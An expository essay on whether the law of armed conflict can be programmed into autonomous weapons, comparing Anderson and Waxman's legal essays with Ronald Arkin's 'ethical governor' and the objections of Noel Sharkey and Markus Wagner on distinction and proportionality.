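# Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman on Ronald Arkin and whether the laws of war can be programmed

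## The authors, their essays and the rules to be programmed

The laws of war are the international rules on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Lawyers also call them the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. States wrote them for people, such as the soldier who aims a weapon and the commander who orders an attack. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator, so its software would have to keep it within the same rules. Roboticists, lawyers and campaigners have argued since the late 2000s over whether anyone can write such software.

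Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out a design for programming the laws of war into robots in a 2007 technical report and in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Its central component, an "ethical governor", checks each lethal action the robot proposes and suppresses any that breaks a coded rule. Kenneth Anderson, a professor of international law at American University in Washington, and Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had held senior posts at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, approached the subject as a question of regulation. Between 2012 and 2017 they wrote four substantial essays on it, one of them with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. They opposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons. They also held that nobody yet knows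 whether a machine can meet the legal standard, and that the only way to find out is to build and test such machines.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

In their first essay, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, Anderson and Waxman (2012) had no official American definition of autonomy to work from, so they borrowed a distinction from engineering. An automated machine carries out pre-programmed actions in a controlled setting, while an autonomous one generates its own actions to suit a changing and unpredictable setting. Seven months later, on November 21, 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by a human operator. Anderson and Waxman used that definition from then on.

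Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, read "select" in the definition as choosing among targets. This excludes landmines, which go off without an operator but are triggered by pressure, and limits the discussion to weapons that use some computing power to choose. Certain anti-missile systems, such as the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, already meet the definition or come close to it. They shoot at other machines, mostly where there are few civilians, and their operators can override them.

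The definition also depends on the operator. One robot might spot an enemy weapon and alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later model might fire unless the soldier vetoes the attack. If the soldier has half a second to decide, or no independent information, the veto means little. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, their 2013 paper for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, Anderson and Waxman pointed out that a system its owners believe to be merely automated might then be autonomous in effect.

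The 2012 directive is no longer in force. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25 of that year under the same number, cancelled and replaced it. According to Breaking Defense, a trade news site, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained an approval flowchart and a working group, but put no major new limits on developing such weapons. Commanders and operators must still act in accordance with the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the Pentagon's own news service. (Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may or must use force in a given mission.)

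On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which argues that rival groups still use the term "autonomous weapons" in incompatible ways. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of the term.

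### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

A lawful machine would have to satisfy the rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but much of its content binds them as customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Article 48 sets out the rule of *distinction*. Attackers must at all times tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and attack only the combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire on an enemy tank crossing a field but not on the tractor beside it. The law requires reasonable judgment in the circumstances, so a mistake does not by itself prove a violation. The difficulty depends heavily on place. Aircraft fighting over open ocean will hardly ever meet a civilian, but in a contested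 town fighters and residents share the same streets.

*Proportionality*, in Article 51(5)(b), applies once the attacker has found a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Suppose an enemy supply truck, which is a military objective, stops in a crowded market. A bomb that destroyed the truck and killed thirty shoppers would almost certainly break the rule, though bombing the same truck on an empty road would not. The comparison is between the harm and the advantage that the attacker could reasonably anticipate. These are different kinds of things, and as Anderson and Waxman concede, lawyers have no accepted formula for weighing them that gives a definite answer in a particular case.

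Article 57, on *precautions in attack*, requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. If bombing an arms factory at night, when the workers are at home, would achieve the same military result as bombing it at noon, the commander should bomb it at night. "Feasible" leaves room for discretion, and lawyers judge the decision by the information available to the commander at the time.

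In 2012, Anderson and Waxman named distinction and proportionality as the baseline, and in the Hoover paper they mentioned precautions only in a parenthesis, among other rules one could add. The 2014 article discusses precautions fully and concludes that, in the long run, they might be the hardest part of targeting law for a machine to meet wherever civilians are present. An attacker has to anticipate conditions and plan around them, and a machine operating entirely on its own would have to do both. For the foreseeable future, though, Anderson and colleagues expected the duty to stay with commanders, because most precautions are part of planning an operation and few are part of firing a particular missile.

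That last point applies to all three rules. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to hunt submarines in empty water has settled most of the legal questions before switching it on. How many are left for the software depends on where the commander sends the weapon and on its settings.

### Weapons review

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons review. The American military has long carried out such reviews, although the United States is not a party to the protocol. Military lawyers have rejected some weapons, including blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber tools.

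Whether Article 36 binds the United States as customary law is less clear than the practice. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman thought the United States almost certainly considered itself bound in this way. Two years later, writing with Reisner, they said more cautiously that neither the United States nor Israel appeared to have taken an official position on every part of the article.

The reviewers first look at the weapon as such. Anderson and colleagues give three grounds on which it can fail outright:

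- By its nature nobody can aim it at a specific military target.
- By its nature it causes combatants unnecessary suffering, as a shell filled with glass that X-rays cannot detect would do.
- Its harmful effects escape control, as those of a released virus would.

Few weapons fail on any of these grounds, and the three lawyers argue that autonomy alone is no reason to fail one. They anticipate an objection on the third ground. Software that works with probabilities or keeps learning may make choices its designers could not predict, so a weapon that uses it might be called uncontrolled. They reply that the rule concerns harmful effects that nobody can contain once released, and that a machine can make unpredictable decisions without having such effects. This is a persuasive reading of the treaty, but it leaves the worry about unpredictable choices to the next stage of the review.

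Legal reviewers ask where, and under what limits, a force may lawfully use an autonomous weapon. They might find a system unlawful in street fighting but lawful in the open desert. To decide, they need tests of how well its sensors and algorithms perform. A legal requirement such as "distinguish civilians from combatants" has to become something an engineer can measure. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this was far off in 2014, citing an International Committee of the Red Cross report that found no standard methods for testing autonomous systems.

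In their first two essays, Anderson and Waxman also wanted lawyers involved from the research stage, because once a state has spent heavily on a design, its reviewers will tend to justify it. Arkin's governor fits this demand rather well, since it makes legal compliance a design requirement from the start.

### Arkin in the four essays

Despite that fit, none of the four essays describes the governor or goes through its parts. Anderson and Waxman engage with Arkin only in a few footnotes, an acknowledgement, a citation in brackets and one sentence of agreement.

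Anderson and Waxman wrote the first essay for *Policy Review*, a general-interest journal that printed no footnotes, so they posted an annotated draft, dated April 5, 2012, on the research repository SSRN. They name Arkin only in the notes to that draft. In note 1 they thank him and other experts, including Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons. In note 30 they cite pages 43 to 53 of the 2007 report, on distinction and proportionality, as "one of the most ambitious" attempts to program the two rules. In the main text they mention only "some leading roboticists" and then sketch in a few sentences, in their own terms as lawyers, how a programmer might begin on each rule.

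Anderson announced the essay in May 2012 in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris that probably explains this brevity. He wrote that one can start from the imagined end-state, a fully autonomous robot soldier, and ask what legal and ethical tests it would have to pass, or start from present technology and follow it forward in small steps. Arkin's governor addresses the first kind of question, which includes how to turn proportionality into an algorithm. Anderson thought that exercise important, but he and Waxman chose the second approach because automation was arriving piecemeal and often in parts of a system other than the weapon.

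By the time of the Hoover paper the debate had become public. In its report *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, the month of the Pentagon directive, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and judged that they appeared unable to comply with the laws of war. Anderson and Waxman argued against a ban in the Hoover paper. In note 28 they rate Arkin's work slightly higher than before, as "perhaps the most ambitious" effort, and cite the same eleven pages. Note 29 lists writers on the other side, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, who had directly challenged Arkin's assumptions. Their sketch of the programming problem is longer this time and includes learning from past cases and the question of how confident a machine must be before it fires, but they attribute none of this to Arkin. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a short post from October, Anderson and Waxman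 (2013) announced a magazine piece developing the paper's case against a ban and did not mention Arkin.

The 2014 article followed a meeting that May at which the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms, discussed autonomous weapons at length. The article does not mention Arkin, even in its notes, but its judgement of the research covers his work. It states that systems able to assess whether a person is a civilian, or to estimate civilian harm, as part of their own targeting decisions "do not exist today", and that research towards them "remains in the realm of theory".

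Anderson and Waxman (2017) repeated that verdict almost word for word in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, and added a reference to Arkin's 2009 book. In earlier footnotes they had described Arkin's work as the most ambitious effort, and they now cited it as their example of work that was still theoretical. The two descriptions are compatible, and together they fairly summarize what the two lawyers thought of his work.

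A few pages later, they adopt a view of Arkin's for the only time. They see no reason in principle why an autonomous system could not satisfy targeting law, but they call it an open question whether one will. They agree with Arkin that this should be treated as a hypothesis, which attempts to build such machines will prove or disprove. Note 3 traces the idea to a public panel at the University of Pennsylvania's law school on November 14, 2014, where Arkin spoke of a "testable hypothesis". They took from him a point about method and did not ask whether his own design had passed any such test.

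## Arkin's ethical governor and the rule of distinction

In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), his final report to the US Army Research Office, Arkin describes the aim of his project as an artificial "conscience" for a robot. The ethical governor is the last check in that design before the robot fires. Arkin built a prototype with two students in his laboratory, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. He took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits.

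### From a proposed attack to a decision

A robot of this kind has a controller, which decides what to do next, and actuators, which move it and release its weapons. The governor sits between them. Arkin's team described it as more or less a bolt-on part, which engineers could add to robots of quite different designs. If ρ is the action that the controller proposes, and P is the set of lethal actions that the coded rules permit, then for any lethal ρ:

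governor(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in P, and no action otherwise.

In the prototype, "no action" means that the robot carries on with its mission without firing.

The set P is too large to list, so the governor works it out from stored constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, while obligations to fire come only from the rules of engagement. The software keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key authorisation. The orders for a particular mission go into a short-term memory. Every constraint carries a flag that marks it as active or inactive, and the governor ignores the inactive ones. The flag lets a military load the right orders for each mission, but it also records an operator's overrides, so the protection depends on how well the military controls who may switch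 a constraint off.

The prototype's constraint on cultural landmarks is a typical entry. Its type is "prohibition" and its origin is "laws of war". A description in ordinary English explains that nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Then comes the logical form, which the software tests against the facts:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

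If both statements are true, the prohibition applies and the robot may not fire. The rule in the description protects a museum, but the formula also protects an enemy tank parked beside it, even though the law might allow a force to attack the tank. Somebody also has to decide how many metres count as "near". Turning even a fairly simple rule into code therefore involved a legal choice, in this case a cautious one.

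The facts come from an evidence step, in which the software converts what the sensors detect, the proposed action, the boundaries of the mission and any outside intelligence into short statements such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It posts these on a shared list, which the team called a blackboard, and rebuilds the list each time the controller proposes an action. A logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp then compares the statements with the active constraints.

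The checks run in a fixed order. They begin only if the robot is authorized to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility.

1. Has the system identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it does not attack.
2. Is any active prohibition true? If even one is, it does not attack.
3. Is any active obligation true? If none is, it does not attack and continues the mission.
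4. Can it find a weapon and an aiming point that keep the expected harm within a set limit? If not, it does not attack.

An order to destroy every enemy convoy thus cannot override an active prohibition, because the software never weighs the two against each other. The robot also holds its fire if it has permission to fire but no duty to do so. When a prohibition stops an attack, the software checks whether the target has surrendered or is wounded, and if so it sends friendly forces a request to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the broken constraint to the operator and to the robot's planning system, which can look for another course of action. The plain-English descriptions exist for these reports.

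### Distinction as a number

The governor applies the rule of distinction at the first of those checks, but most of the work of distinguishing targets happens before it starts. The robot's perception system must assign each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty value λ. Before the mission, somebody sets a certainty threshold τ for each class. A target perceived as a combatant becomes eligible for attack only if λ reaches τ. If λ falls short, the robot may manoeuvre for a better look.

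Arkin's team acknowledged that this rests on the major assumption that a machine can identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle and soundly estimate the uncertainty of each identification. They wanted the governor to refine each identification with intelligence from a military data network, probably by a probabilistic method, but had not determined which one. The design therefore explains only what a robot should do once it has identified a target.

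Arkin's early account of the unsolved problems leaves this one out. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, a post on his blog about security, reproduced the conclusion of Arkin's 2007 report, which lists four "daunting problems":

- turning treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that a machine can reason with in real time
- making sure that the robot's designed behaviours stay within strict ethical limits
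- adapting the constraints and the robot's behaviour after a violation
- making clear who is responsible for sending the machine on its mission

All four concern rules, behaviour or responsibility. In 2010, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin printed nearly the same list but added a fifth item, perception software that could tell targets apart better than existing software did, "especially with regard to combatant-noncombatant status". This was a sensible correction, because the other checks are not designed to catch a mistake about who is a combatant. If the perception system labels a farmer as a combatant with high certainty, the remaining checks cover where he is standing, what the orders are and who else might be hurt.

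### What the simulations tested

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flew a set route over two kill zones, areas where its orders allowed it to attack. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

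In one run, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller proposed an attack. The evidence step recorded that the system had identified the target, that the target was in the kill zone, and that it was near a cultural landmark, since the software counted the cemetery as one. The landmark triggered the prohibition, so the governor blocked the attack and reported why.

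In another run, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out every attack, and the drone's orders required it to engage enemy convoys. The governor searched for a place to drop a bomb that would spare both buildings and found one, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

These runs showed that the logic did what its designers intended when the inputs were right, but they did not test distinction. In both runs the system had identified the enemy correctly and confidently before the governor began its checks, and the team reported no rate of mistaken identifications. Mourners at a real funeral would probably include civilians, but the governor stopped the attack on the funeral because of the cemetery. If the same group had been walking along an open road, the landmark rule would not have applied, and their safety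 would have depended on the perception system and the estimate of civilian harm.

Arkin claimed no more than this. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a 2013 reply to the calls for a ban, he described the work as "baby-steps" and the prototype as a proof of concept that his laboratory had tested in simulation. He added that far better approaches might exist.

### Lists, examples and thresholds

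Anderson and Waxman started with how a machine would recognise a lawful target, which the governor's design takes as given. In the Hoover paper they proposed that programmers begin with a list of clearly lawful targets, such as a person or weapon firing at the robot, and build up gradually. The software would learn from examples what lawful targets have in common, so that it could recognise some that were not on the list. Comparison with past cases and fast simulations might improve the learning. Alternatively, sensors might pick out particular enemy fighters whose identity the military already knew. Anderson and Waxman suggested that such software might in the end only propose targets to a human operator.

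The first step on that route is easy, and it can mislead. Anderson and Waxman warned that some state would probably build and sell a weapon for use in cities full of civilians that would attack whatever was firing and seemed hostile, with no ability to take the civilians into account. They thought such weapons much easier to make than lawful ones.

They also saw that any machine's judgement about a target would be probabilistic, as a soldier's is, so somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough. They wrote that the right threshold will almost certainly vary with the mission and the setting. Arkin's design allows for this, since the threshold is set for each mission. Arkin also reported that 66% of participants in an online survey for the same Army project wanted a robot to meet higher ethical standards than a soldier.

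An invented example shows why place matters so much. Suppose a town holds 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters. A classifier, meaning software that sorts inputs into classes, correctly flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians. It will flag 19 of the 20 fighters and about 20 of the 980 civilians. Roughly half of the people it flags are civilians, although it is right about each group at least 95% of the time. The table applies the same error rates to other places.

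| Invented setting | Fighters | Civilians | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 20 | 980 | 19 | about 20 | 51% |
| Contested front line | 500 | 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| Area with no civilians | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 0% |

In general, if b is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters that the software catches and f the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person really is a fighter is

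s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

For the town this gives 0.019 ÷ 0.0386, or about 49%. To reduce civilians to one in twenty of those flagged while still catching 19 fighters, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

This is a problem for the governor's threshold. Suppose the engineers tested the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, as on the front line in the table. A flag would be right 98% of the time, so they might have the software report a certainty of 0.98. A commander who set the threshold at 0.95 would seem to have a margin of safety. In the town, the software would still report 0.98 but be wrong about half the time. Raising the threshold would reduce the errors but also let more fighters go, and the reported certainty would still be wrong for that town. Setting a threshold for each mission therefore works only if somebody also corrects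 the certainty values for the place where the robot will operate. This error cannot occur where there are no civilians, even if the classifier is poor.

### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought that Anderson and Waxman had relied on work that did not exist. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) objected that Arkin, the only roboticist they had cited, discussed distinction and proportionality without doing research on either. Sharkey called the governor a "back-end system" that depended entirely on information from other systems, which other people had yet to develop.

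This is correct about distinction, and Arkin's team assumed the same. Sharkey overstated the case when he added that the governor had no inference engine, because the prototype's Lisp interpreter drew logical conclusions from facts and constraints. But it could not do the common-sense reasoning that Sharkey had in mind.

His argument that robots could not comply with distinction had three parts, one of which was about sensing. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might establish that something is a human being, but not much more. Face recognition worked on still faces in the laboratory, but British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. He also cited the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives onto the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft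 station from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey also argued that a programmer has to specify every step, and the law doesn't define a civilian precisely enough for that. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, he wrote, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. He added that even a robot with excellent sensors would lack the battlefield awareness that lets a soldier make sense of what he sees. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond any feasible computation, though he conceded in a footnote that as a scientist he could not rule out a surprise.

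At an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross in March 2014, he said that automatic target recognition worked only in uncluttered scenes and on military objects, such as tanks in a desert or ships at sea. He said that methods for determining whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline yet".

The objection about sensing is the most dated, because Sharkey was describing the machine vision of 2014, which has since improved a great deal. The knitting pattern is dated too, because image-recognition software now learns from labelled examples and needs no written definition, much as Anderson and Waxman had proposed. But somebody still has to label the examples, which is easy only when the people in them are soldiers in uniform. For a man in ordinary clothes, the right label may depend on what he did an hour ago or is about to do, which a picture of him does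 not show, however good the camera. To show that a present-day system overcomes this difficulty, a military would need to measure its error rates on people, in the kind of place where it meant to use the weapon.

Sharkey also objected to the vocabulary. He borrowed the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, who used it for programmers' habit of naming code after what they hope it will do. McDermott's remedy was to give the code a name such as "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed in it. Sharkey applied this to another part of Arkin's design, a "guilt" function, which is a single number that rises with each perceived violation and disables the weapons when it passes a limit. He compared it to a thermostat. The warning seems to apply even better to "TargetDiscriminated". If it were renamed G0034, readers would easily see that the landmark rule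 depends on a statement that some other system has to establish as true.

Arkin based his case on a comparison with soldiers. He expected robots to behave better than people do under fire, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It might carry sensors that no soldier has, such as radar that works through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person could. It would not feel fear or anger, or fall into "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cited this tendency as a probable factor when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also cited a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General in which 17% of soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

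Much of this concerns soldiers who know the rule and break it, and has little bearing on whether a machine can recognise a civilian. Sharkey similarly argued that bad behaviour by some soldiers does not show that robots would do better. Arkin's argument about self-protection is relevant to distinction, however, because a machine that does not need to protect itself can require much more certainty before firing than a frightened nineteen-year-old, and can wait for a better look. This helps when waiting resolves the doubt, but less so when fighters deliberately look like civilians.

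Arkin and Sharkey debated in person in Geneva on May 13, 2014, at the first UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Wareham (2014) recorded the exchange in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which she coordinated and which took Sharkey's side. Arkin called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said a ban was premature. Sharkey replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for such weapons to comply with distinction, and called Arkin's hopes for the technology a "dream". The next day Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, told the meeting that computers could not yet tell civilians from combatants but that one could assume they would some day. The British delegation said that the technology "is not there and may never be".

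Arkin and Sharkey disagreed less about the technology of the day than the debate suggests. Arkin told the same meeting that nobody should deploy these weapons unless they could comply with the law, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. In his 2013 reply, he had called discriminating between targets on the spot, and recognizing people who are wounded or surrendering, "profound technological challenges". He saw no fundamental scientific barrier to solving them, but expected solutions "not soon and not easily", and he did not intend the robots for the counterinsurgency wars of the time. He and Sharkey disagreed about what to do given an uncertain future. Sharkey wanted a ban before states had invested heavily, while Arkin wanted the research to continue because it might save civilians.

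Arkin later described the limited uses he had in mind, which were high-intensity war between states and specialised missions such as guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, countering snipers and clearing rooms. A fallible classifier is well suited to guarding the perimeter, since few civilians should be there, but not to clearing rooms, where a robot may find a family in one room and a gunman in the next.

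## Proportionality as a calculation

The governor's last check is its version of proportionality. After a proposed attack passes the other checks, the software has to choose a weapon and a release point and decide whether the civilian harm it expects is acceptable. Anderson and Waxman sketched a different calculation for the same rule. Each calculation fits on half a page but requires a number that no sensor can provide.

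### Searching for the least harm

Arkin's team took its guiding idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that an attacker must not only aim at the enemy but also actively try to reduce the harm to civilians. The prototype therefore stored a few invented figures for each weapon on the simulated drone. Against a small convoy, a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance of success and endangered civilians within 20 feet. A 500-pound bomb had a 90% chance and endangered them within 2,000 feet. The software then worked through these steps:

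1. Take the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. List the release positions from which it would do so, and discard any that breaks a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital.
3. Estimate the harm from each remaining position, which the code calls "carnage", and keep the position with the least.
4. If even that harm is "too high given military necessity", switch to a less effective weapon and start again. If no weapon is left, do not attack.

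Suppose the bomb has four release positions, with 1, 3, 4 and 6 expected civilian deaths, and the first would also damage a hospital. The software discards the first because of the hospital and chooses the position with 3 expected deaths. The drone drops the bomb if the limit is 5, but tries a missile instead if the limit is 2. The search does not help anyone decide which limit is right.

The prototype took the limit from a small table of values that the team described as purely hypothetical. The table ranked the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5. Level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 justified low damage, levels 3 and 4 justified medium damage, and level 5 justified high damage. The convoy near the hospital was at level 2, so the governor could accept the likely deaths in the taxi as "low". At level 1 it would have had to refuse the same attack. The team, not the software,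 had assigned the level. The top row is also hard to reconcile with the law. Unless "high" has an upper limit, the governor would never reject an attack on a level 5 target as excessive, and the treaty makes no such exception for valuable targets.

Only the fourth step of this procedure applies the rule of proportionality. Most of the procedure searches for the least harmful way to attack, which is one of the precautions that Article 57 requires. Even as a precaution, the search is incomplete because it stops at the first weapon whose harm falls within the limit, without checking whether a smaller weapon could destroy the same target with less harm.

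### Subtracting harm from advantage

Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2012 that, for a programmer's purposes, proportionality means measuring the expected civilian harm and the military advantage, subtracting one from the other, and comparing the balance with "some determined standard" of what is excessive. They described the same procedure in the Hoover paper.

Subtraction needs a common unit, so somebody has to decide how much advantage makes up for one unit of harm. If A is the advantage, H the harm and w this exchange rate, the procedure amounts to

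balance = A − w × H,

and the weapon may not attack if the balance falls below the standard. Take an invented attack with an advantage of 10, a harm of 3 and a standard of zero.

| How much harm counts (w) | Balance | Most harm that an advantage of 10 would justify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | +4 | 5 | Attack |
| Threefold | +1 | 3.3 | Attack |
| Fourfold | −2 | 2.5 | Do not attack |

Only the exchange rate changes from row to row; the target, the bomb and the people nearby stay the same. The third column shows how closely the two procedures are related. With a standard of zero, the lawyers' version permits any harm up to A ÷ w. Arkin's table supplies the same kind of limit, which means somebody has already applied an exchange rate to set it.

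The programmer also has to choose the standard. One who read "excessive" as "clearly out of proportion" might set it at minus 3, which would allow the attack in the bottom row. Under a fixed standard of this kind, the result also depends on the attack's scale. With ten times the advantage and ten times the harm, the balance would be minus 20 and the weapon would not fire, although the harm per unit of advantage would be the same. The treaty forbids harm that is excessive "in relation to" the advantage, which suggests a ratio more than a difference. Anderson and Waxman were describing the task in outline, and a working program would also have to specify which of the two to use.

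### Unlike values

Anderson and Waxman did not claim to know how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In three successive essays they called the comparison "apples and oranges", though they said lawyers could at least recognise gross excess. In the Hoover paper they wrote that a programmer would have to attach values to targets, objects and "categories of human beings". They thought engineers were a long way from doing this for places full of civilians, "even in basic conceptualizing", and that the ethical and legal engineering mattered as much as the software. Choosing the weights is therefore partly an ethical task, and skill in programming does not particularly qualify someone to do it.

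Lawyers had met the same difficulty with human pilots. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, reviewed NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year, in which about 500 civilians died. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, it gave two easy cases. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp merely because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but a farmer ploughing nearby does not protect an ammunition dump. Most cases are less clear, the committee wrote, because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". It listed four questions that remain open once a lawyer has decided to apply the rule:

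- what relative values to give to military advantage and to civilian harm
- what to include in the totals
- over what period and area to measure them
- how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces in order to spare civilians

A programmer would have to answer all four questions before the first mission. Arkin's prototype shows how easily a programmer can answer one without noticing. Its estimate of carnage included combatants and friendly forces as well as civilians and buildings, whereas the legal rule counts only civilians and civilian objects on that side of the comparison. The fourth question may be easier for a robot, since its owners can accept losing it.

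The committee proposed to leave the relative values to the "reasonable military commander". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would choose the same values, and it expected commanders from different armies to disagree in close cases. But it thought commanders would agree in many other cases. On this view, more than one exchange rate may be lawful, and a programmer can be confident only that some are far too low.

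Armed forces already use software for one side of the comparison. Anderson and colleagues noted in 2014 that American targeting officers sometimes run programs to estimate the likely collateral damage from a particular munition. The results depend on the assumptions fed in, and the programs do not compare the damage with the military advantage. In Afghanistan, American forces followed a procedure called the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology, in which the estimated number of civilian casualties determined whether they had to seek a superior's approval for the attack. A commander cannot tell from such an estimate whether the target justifies the casualties, because the military advantage cannot be calculated from blast radii and population figures. The advantage of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what both armies plan to do next.

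### Whose judgement goes into the code

Markus Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, thought these difficulties ruled out most uses of autonomous weapons. Wagner, then a law professor at the University of Miami, argued that lawyers can define "excessive" only case by case. With an autonomous weapon, someone in the programmer's office has to make that decision in advance, without having seen the attack. The software would have to value the military advantage, set an acceptable level of civilian loss and relate the two. Wagner regarded these as qualitative judgements, which people make better than machines do. Since states had not agreed on the elements of the rule after decades of discussion, he thought it "potentially naïve" to expect a correct answer from quantitative analysis.

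Wagner asked whose judgement the programmers would copy. In an example he took from the writer P. W. Singer, a general watched two hours of video from another continent and ordered a compound destroyed, although civilians were inside. Insurgents had been openly carrying weapons in and out, and the general reasoned that the civilians should have understood that it had become a target. Wagner thought this application of the law was debatable at the very least. Programmers cannot simply copy what generals do, because a general can get the law wrong.

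If reasonable commanders may differ, a machine whose decisions stayed within their range would seem to satisfy the same standard, so disagreement among people does not by itself show that a machine would break the law. Wagner's point about timing is harder to answer, because a commander's misjudgment of one attack is confined to that attack, while a badly chosen exchange rate would govern every attack by every copy of the weapon until somebody changed it.

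Wagner concluded that fully autonomous weapons could lawfully operate only against remote targets with little chance of civilians nearby, which would make them useless for the large majority of operations. In a later article, *The dehumanization of international humanitarian law*, he tied a similar conclusion to "current technology". He recommended that no country deploy such a system until it had established that the system met the law's requirements and had dealt with the ethical and political objections.

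### Learning from past decisions

Human soldiers also find the proportionality test hard. Anderson and colleagues observed that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can truly apply it. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a machine to be perfect, but it doesn't help an engineer program the test.

In the Hoover paper, Anderson and Waxman suggested that machine-learning software could study examples of human judgements about proportionality and extract working rules from them. Some military lawyers already work this way, comparing a new attack with earlier ones. Past decisions can reveal an exchange rate between advantage and harm that nobody has written down. Suppose a commander approved an attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 3, but refused one with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 4. If an attack is allowed when its advantage minus its weighted harm is at least zero,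 harm must count between 2.5 and 3.3 times as much as advantage. If a second commander refused both attacks, no single rate would fit both commanders, and the engineers would have to choose between their judgements or average them. The engineers would also need the advantage as a number, but commanders do not normally record it that way.

Courts offer few examples to learn from. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman knew of only one judgment that had held a commander liable for a good-faith mistake in weighing harm against advantage. The Yugoslavia tribunal had issued it against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, and the tribunal's appeals chamber overturned it in November 2012.

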